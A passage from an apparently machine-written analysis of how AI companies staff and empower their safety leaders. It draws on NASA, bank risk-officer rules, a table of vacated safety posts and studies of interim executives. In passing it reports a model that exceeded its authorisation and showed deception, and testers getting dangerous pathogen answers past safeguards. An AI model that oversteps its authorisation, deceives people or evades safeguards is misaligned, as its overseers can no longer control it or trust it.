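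A shuttle launch also had a date and a formal review at which someone could object. Some of the worst AI incidents of 2026 began in internal tests, which had no launch to delay. Responders at OpenAI let a cyber evaluation continue on 27 June without a readiness review, and an independent safety chief might have learned of their decision only after the attack on Hugging Face.

The NASA evidence also has limits. The investigators studied one organisation after a disaster and compared it with three they had chosen for their good records. One was the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that independently verifies launches for the US Air Force. The report gives a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets checked in this way, against 14.6% in the commercial sector. The Air Force may also have used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch, so the gap doesn't measure the value of independence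 alone.

### Chief risk officers in banks

Banking rules are more specific about the person in charge. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets standards that national authorities put into practice. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010 and is still current.

Under Principle 6 of the *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, as summarized by the Bank for International Settlements, banks should have an independent risk management function, led by a chief risk officer, with "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board". The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal and any other change to the post. A bank that removes its risk officer should disclose this publicly.

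These protections address the risk to a reviewer's career much more directly than anything the five AI companies have published. A chief executive who wants to replace the risk officer has to explain why to the directors, and the public learns of the change. A bank that followed the principles could not move its chief risk officer to other work without announcing it, as OpenAI did with two successive heads of preparedness.

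Two studies of the 2007–2008 financial crisis suggest that independent risk officers helped. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis than other banks, including those whose officer reported to the chief executive.

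In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Those with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to rare, very large losses during it.

This is better evidence than Schuett could find for the three lines model as a whole, because it concerns results and not just managers' opinions. But it doesn't prove that the officers caused the difference. A cautious board may both appoint an independent risk officer and lend carefully, in which case the bank would have done well with almost anyone in the post.

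Applying the results to AI adds further uncertainty, because safety forecasts are harder to check there. Banks see loans go bad every quarter, so a risk officer can compare forecasts with losses and gain or lose the board's confidence. An AI safety chief often has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If she delays a model by two months and no catastrophe follows, the directors can't tell whether the delay prevented one.

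A bank's shareholders bear many of its losses, which gives directors a selfish reason to listen to the risk officer. But much of the harm from an AI-assisted pathogen or cyberattack would fall on people who own no shares in the AI company. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only its mission in safety decisions, and Anthropic's Trust, are attempts to deal with this difference. Bank supervisors can also examine a bank and order changes, so its risk officer has a powerful outside ally that a head of safety at an AI company mostly lacks.

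### Embedded staff with a line to the board

Most of the argument for integration is about making a model safer, and most of the argument for independence is about judging whether it is safe enough. A company can give these tasks to different people.

Suppose Harrow employs 40 safety staff. It leaves 34 of them in research, where they work on training, filters and most of the tests. The other six form a checking unit, and only the board's risk committee can dismiss its head. For each release, the unit repeats three of the twelve tests for severe risks, and the research department doesn't know in advance which three. The unit also reads the records of the other nine.

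In the pathogen case, one of the testers in research would still get 11 dangerous answers past the safeguards. The unit would then repeat the attack and send its own result to the committee with the original numbers. The head of research could still argue that 4 was the relevant figure, but he could no longer keep the 11 out of the launch summary.

A unit of six will miss things that 40 people would find. Its members may also see less of the daily work, and researchers may treat them as inspectors. But the design leaves most safety staff where they can influence training, and the unit makes it riskier for those staff or their manager to present a weak result as strong.

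Harrow could instead keep all 40 safety staff in research and give them a second reporting line. The head of research would decide what they work on, while a safety executive who answers to the risk committee would approve their promotions and dismissals. Any of them could send an objection to that executive without their manager editing it. The executive would need her own staff, because the committee's part-time directors can't supervise 40 people.

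Having safety staff report to two managers preserves more of the researchers' trust than a checking unit does, but nobody can be sure whose instructions prevail when the managers disagree. At the Johnson Space Center, one man's overlapping duties confused the lines of authority so badly that investigators wrote that the arrangement "almost defies explanation". A company that wants two reporting lines has to state in advance which manager decides what, and which questions go to the committee.

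Neither design includes a veto. In 2002, a task force proposed one for the space shuttle, giving an independent safety function one of three "keys" needed for a launch. The Columbia investigators thought the proposal imperfect but agreed that such a function should be able to stop launch preparations. At an AI company, research, product and safety could each hold a key. The head of safety would then share responsibility for every launch she allowed, and might come under more pressure than an adviser would.

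The small checking unit seems the best of these designs as a first step for a company that wants to keep safety staff under the research department. It needs the least reorganisation, and it addresses the conflict of interest that NASA's investigators documented most clearly. The bank studies also give some support for having the unit's head report to the board. However, the unit would need its own computing time. If the research department could refuse its requests for computing time, the unit would resemble NASA's safety office after 1986, which reported directly to the administrator but depended on other departments for the resources it needed.

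## Interim and vacant safety posts: how they are used and what they change

A checking unit like the one proposed for Harrow needs a head who stays long enough to be useful. AI companies have often left senior safety posts empty, combined them with other jobs or abolished them. The table lists the known cases since 2023, in order of the date the previous holder left.

| Post | Previous holder | Gap | Stated reason | Outcome |
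|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of trust and safety, OpenAI | Dave Willner, July 2023 | About five months | None reported | Abolished; three teams instead |
| Head of Responsible AI, Meta | Not named, November 2023 | None | Staff would continue the work elsewhere | Team broken up |
| Heads of Superalignment, OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, May 2024 | None | Integration with other research | Abolished |
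| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Aleksander Madry, July 2024 | None | None announced | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over |
| Head of alignment, OpenAI | John Schulman, August 2024 | Unclear | None reported | Mia Glaese in post by July 2026, then given a wider job |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Sam McCandlish, October 2024 | None | None reported | Jared Kaplan, alongside his job as chief science officer |
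| Head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Miles Brundage, October 2024 | None | None beyond his exit | Abolished |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Quiñonero Candela, about March 2025 | About 11 months | Several teams shared the work | Dylan Scandinaro, February 2026 |
| Head of Mission Alignment, OpenAI | Joshua Achiam, February 2026 | None | Routine reorganisation | Abolished |
| Head of safety, xAI | Jimmy Ba, February 2026 | Unclear | None reported for the post | Successor unclear |
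| Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Johannes Heidecke, July 2026 | None; Saachi Jain as interim head | Reorganisation of safety and research | No permanent appointment announced |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Scandinaro, about July 2026 | No successor named | Streamlining, though OpenAI denies disbanding the team | Leaders for three areas of risk, under Jain |

Some posts were filled only part-time. SiliconANGLE reports that Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng both oversaw preparedness after Madry's reassignment. Weng did this on top of running Safety Systems, which was already a large job.

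The last row relies on TNW's August article, which reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. He may therefore be the leader for that area under Jain. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" in February. He seems to have been head of preparedness for about five months.

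### What twelve cases can't show

Nine of the twelve cases are from OpenAI, and only Jain had an interim title. With only one such case, nobody can estimate the average effect of interim safety heads, or separate the effect of her title from everything else that happened at OpenAI that summer.

Even many more cases might not be enough, because serious failures are fairly rare. Suppose a serious failure follows 5% of launches under permanent heads and 10% under interim heads. A researcher would need more than 400 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test.

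The list is also biased towards companies whose staff talk to journalists. If Google filled a safety post temporarily for three months, there might be no public trace of it. OpenAI may therefore be less unusual than the table suggests. Its turnover also extends beyond safety. TNW cites a Business Insider count of twelve executives who had left the company in 2026 by mid-August.

### Four uses of an interim appointment

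Interim appointments are common enough that having one isn't in itself a sign of trouble. They made up 18% of new American chief executives in 2025, up from 7% in 2024, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, cited in Corporate Board Member's *Should An “Interim CEO” Be Part of Your Succession Plan?* OpenAI had two interim chief executives, Mira Murati and Emmett Shear, within a week in November 2023.

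A company may use an interim appointment to cover a sudden exit, to try out a candidate, to fill a post while it changes the post's powers, or to avoid making a decision. These reasons can look the same on the day of the announcement, so telling them apart depends on what the company does next.

If the company is covering a sudden exit, a colleague who knows the work should step in with roughly the same duties, and the search for a successor should start soon. A long gap is weak evidence of indecision. OpenAI's head of communications left in January 2026, and Chris Lehane led the team temporarily. The successor, Jill Hazelbaker, was due to start in early December, about eleven months after the exit. UA.News' *Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to join OpenAI*, which relays a report by Fortune, says that OpenAI had already offered her the job in the spring. She declined, and the company hired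 a recruiting firm in the summer.

A company that is trying out an interim head for the permanent job would tell her that she is a candidate, and ideally when it will decide and how it will judge her. It would also give her the difficult parts of the job. These are stronger evidence of a trial than a later promotion, because a company may promote someone who did well even if it had only wanted her to fill in.

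If a company is redesigning the post, its reporting line, duties or decision rights should change during the interim period, and the permanent head should take the revised job. OpenAI's preparedness vacancy of 2025 comes close to this pattern. The company named no interim head, but the post had a different place in the hierarchy by the time the company advertised it.

Avoidance is the hardest use to establish because the evidence for it is mostly the lack of an advertisement, recruiter, deadline or change to the job. A private search looks much the same from outside. Willner's old post doesn't quite qualify as avoidance because, according to Techyes, OpenAI did look for a successor.

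One appointment can serve several of these purposes, and the purpose can change. Someone who steps in for a month may do well enough to become a candidate for the permanent post.

### Which use fits Jain's appointment?

Reasonable evidence suggests that Jain was appointed to cover Heidecke's departure. She already knew the work, and Heidecke had about three weeks left, which was enough time for a handover but not for much of a search. TNW reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement but didn't mention an advertisement or a recruiting firm.

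OpenAI also changed the job while she held it. The July memo put Glaese above the post, and by 18 August the leaders for severe risks reported to Jain. This doesn't show that OpenAI made her title interim because it was changing the job, since it could have appointed a permanent head in July and changed the job anyway.

The evidence for a trial is less clear. On 28 September Jain explained to the media why OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, she said the model had exceeded its authorisation and shown high levels of deception. A company might equally give this task to a candidate it was testing, a permanent head, or an interim head who happened to know the test results.

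TheWrap calls her OpenAI's head of safety systems, without "interim". Because the title is exactly Heidecke's old one, this is somewhat better evidence that OpenAI had made her appointment permanent than the spokesperson's wording in August. It isn't proof, since journalists often shorten titles.

There is no good evidence either way on whether OpenAI was avoiding a decision. It would help to know whether OpenAI advertised the post, whether Jain applied, and whether and when OpenAI dropped the word "interim". Comparing the written job descriptions from June and September would show how much of the post had changed.

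### How an interim title could matter

An interim head may have less standing. If a research manager dislikes her request for more tests and expects a new head in eight weeks, he can put off answering until she is replaced. Stalling would be harder with someone who would still be there for the next three launches.

An interim head may also want the permanent job, and may have to disagree with the people who award it. Suppose Harrow's head of safety is interim when a tester gets 11 dangerous answers past the safeguards, and the head of research will choose the permanent head next month. She could please him without hiding the result, just by agreeing that two days of expert effort isn't a realistic attack, which a reasonable person could believe.

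An interim head also plans less far ahead. If a better test for deception takes nine months to build and she expects to leave in four, it makes sense for her to repeat last year's tests. She may also struggle to recruit, because applicants will want to know who their boss will be.

But an insider already knows the tests, their weak points and the people who run them, while an outsider might need months to learn this. Even a temporary head can compare results across different areas of risk, which might not happen while the post is empty.

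An interim head who doesn't want the permanent post may also be more willing to object, depending on where she goes afterwards. If she is returning to the department whose launch she delayed, she still has a good deal to lose.

A permanent title also protects a safety head less than it seems to, as the turnover among OpenAI's heads of preparedness shows. A research manager who remembers that turnover could try to wait for a permanent head to leave, as they might with an interim one. How long people expect a safety head to stay, and who decides when she leaves, probably matter more than whether her title includes "interim".

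A fixed term avoids some of these problems. OpenAI said in 2025 that rotating the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group every year balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. Colleagues know roughly when such a term ends and can plan around it. A company could also appoint an interim head of safety for six months and exclude her from the permanent post. She would then have no reason to please the people choosing her successor, but the company might have ruled out its best candidate.

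### Studies of interim chief executives

Researchers have studied interim chief executives much more than interim safety heads. *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance* (Ballinger and Marcel, 2010) counts a succession as interim when the incumbent has left, the board has announced no permanent successor, and the board has named a particular person to serve in the meantime. By analogy, Jain's appointment qualifies, but the 2025 preparedness vacancy doesn't, because OpenAI named nobody.

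They expected, on theoretical grounds, that the disruption would harm a company's performance even after a permanent successor arrived. Corporate Board Member's *Temporary CEOs Can Introduce Permanent Problems* quotes this sentence as the study's conclusion, but in the abstract it is a prediction that comes before the data. Later researchers do cite the paper as evidence of disruption. In a working paper, He and Zhu attribute such disruption to interim executives' limited authority and to uncertainty about who will lead next.

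According to the magazine strategy+business, a more favourable study by Intintoli, Zhang and Davidson found that temporary appointments rarely lead to poor performance. Studies may disagree partly because fair comparisons are hard to find. A company in trouble is more likely both to lose its chief executive suddenly and to do badly afterwards.

How boards choose interim CEOs further complicates the comparison. *Are interim CEOs just caretakers?* (He) examined 1,936 successions between 1994 and 2014 and found that boards were more likely to give an interim title to candidates whose abilities were uncertain. If such a candidate does badly, the cause could be the person, the company or the temporary title.

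The results on company performance don't apply well to a safety post, because a head of safety has little control over profits. But the explanation for those results, limited authority and uncertainty about the next boss, could apply to a safety team much as it does to a whole company.

### Looking good during the trial period

*Passing Probation* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2015) may be the most relevant of these studies. It examined 145 interim successions at American public companies from 2004 to 2008 for earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better. Interim chief executives did 35.7% more of it than the comparison group. Those whose earnings management was one standard deviation above the average had a 6.1% better chance of getting the permanent job.

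The second effect is fairly small. If an average interim executive had a 40% chance of promotion, a 6.1% improvement would raise it to about 42%, or about 46% if the figure means percentage points. A University of South Carolina summary says interim executives were 35.7% "more likely" to manage earnings, which is a different claim from saying they managed earnings 35.7% more.

A head of safety has no earnings to manage, but she chooses which tests to repeat, which attacks to call realistic and how to word the summary. An interim head who wants the permanent job could use those choices to make her record look good. What counts as a good record depends on who makes the appointment. If a research chief with a launch date decides, a record of punctual approvals will help. After the attack on Hugging Face, though, OpenAI's leaders may have been more impressed by someone willing to hold a model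 back.

The university's summary also reports that managing earnings helped less at companies with effective boards and more coverage by financial analysts. Directors with a background in finance or accounting reduced the manipulation itself. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be directors who can interpret safety tests and outside evaluators who can see the original results. But AI safety tests lack shared rules like those for balance sheets, so even an expert director could struggle to spot a flattering summary.

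### Short horizons and what follows an interim period

*Interim CEO and Corporate Long-term Investment* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) found that companies in an emerging market spent significantly less on research and development while they had an interim chief executive. This supports the concern that an interim head of safety may put less into new safety tests that take longer to build than he or she expects to stay. The effect could be weaker in a safety post, because the head of safety asks for money and computing time and doesn't control the whole budget.

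*A double-edged sword*, a study of Chinese companies outside state ownership from 2010 to 2019, reports that interim chief executives were associated with less socially responsible activity but also less irresponsible activity. The study shows only an association, but perhaps interim leaders avoid anything that might attract attention. An interim head of safety who behaved this way might start no ambitious research programme but also refuse to sign a questionable exception.

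The effects of an interim appointment may continue after the permanent one. *Interim CEO Successions* argues that companies do worse under a chief executive who follows an interim one than under one who takes over directly, because of the disruption, but it also considers that the extra time may help boards choose. If an AI company needs six months to find someone who understands both biological weapons and large models, a rushed permanent appointment could be worse than a competent interim one.

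Boards may also find it hard to correct a bad choice after an interim period. *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs?* (2026) found that successors to interim chief executives were considerably less likely to leave early because of poor performance than successors to permanent ones. Directors seemed to be trying to avoid further harm to the company. Their concern may be justified, since such early exits were associated with falls in the companies' market value.

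This reluctance probably doesn't carry over to safety posts, where a change of head rarely moves the share price and may not become public. OpenAI waited 11 months before hiring Scandinaro and apparently moved him after five. His case shows that a short tenure can follow a long vacancy, though it isn't a direct counterexample to the reluctance because nobody has reported that he did badly.

### Acting officials in US agencies

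American federal agencies have a longer history with temporary leaders than AI companies do. When a post that requires Senate confirmation is empty, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits who may fill it on an acting basis and generally lets them serve for 210 days, with more time while the Senate considers a nominee.

Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor at Stanford, studied acting officials in *Actings* (2020), using records of temporary leaders under several presidents. She takes seriously the common worry that acting officials have less standing with staff and Congress, but she also argues that they can be valuable, since many are experienced people who keep an agency running while politicians disagree over a permanent head.

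An acting federal official generally has the full legal powers of the post. The same is probably true of an interim head of safety systems, since the published accounts don't suggest that Jain had fewer formal powers than Heidecke. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because federal posts have duties set out in law and a president may leave one empty to avoid a Senate vote, which has no equivalent at AI companies.

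O'Connell has also described how, once an acting official's time runs out, an agency can often delegate most of the post's duties to someone who doesn't use the acting title. The work continues, but it becomes harder to tell who is responsible for it. OpenAI's preparedness work was in a similar state in 2025, when several teams did it without anyone holding the title.

No known rule of this kind covers safety posts at AI companies. If OpenAI had adopted the 210-day limit and counted from the report of Jain's appointment on 10 July 2026, it would have had until 5 February 2027 to name a permanent head or explain publicly why it hadn't.
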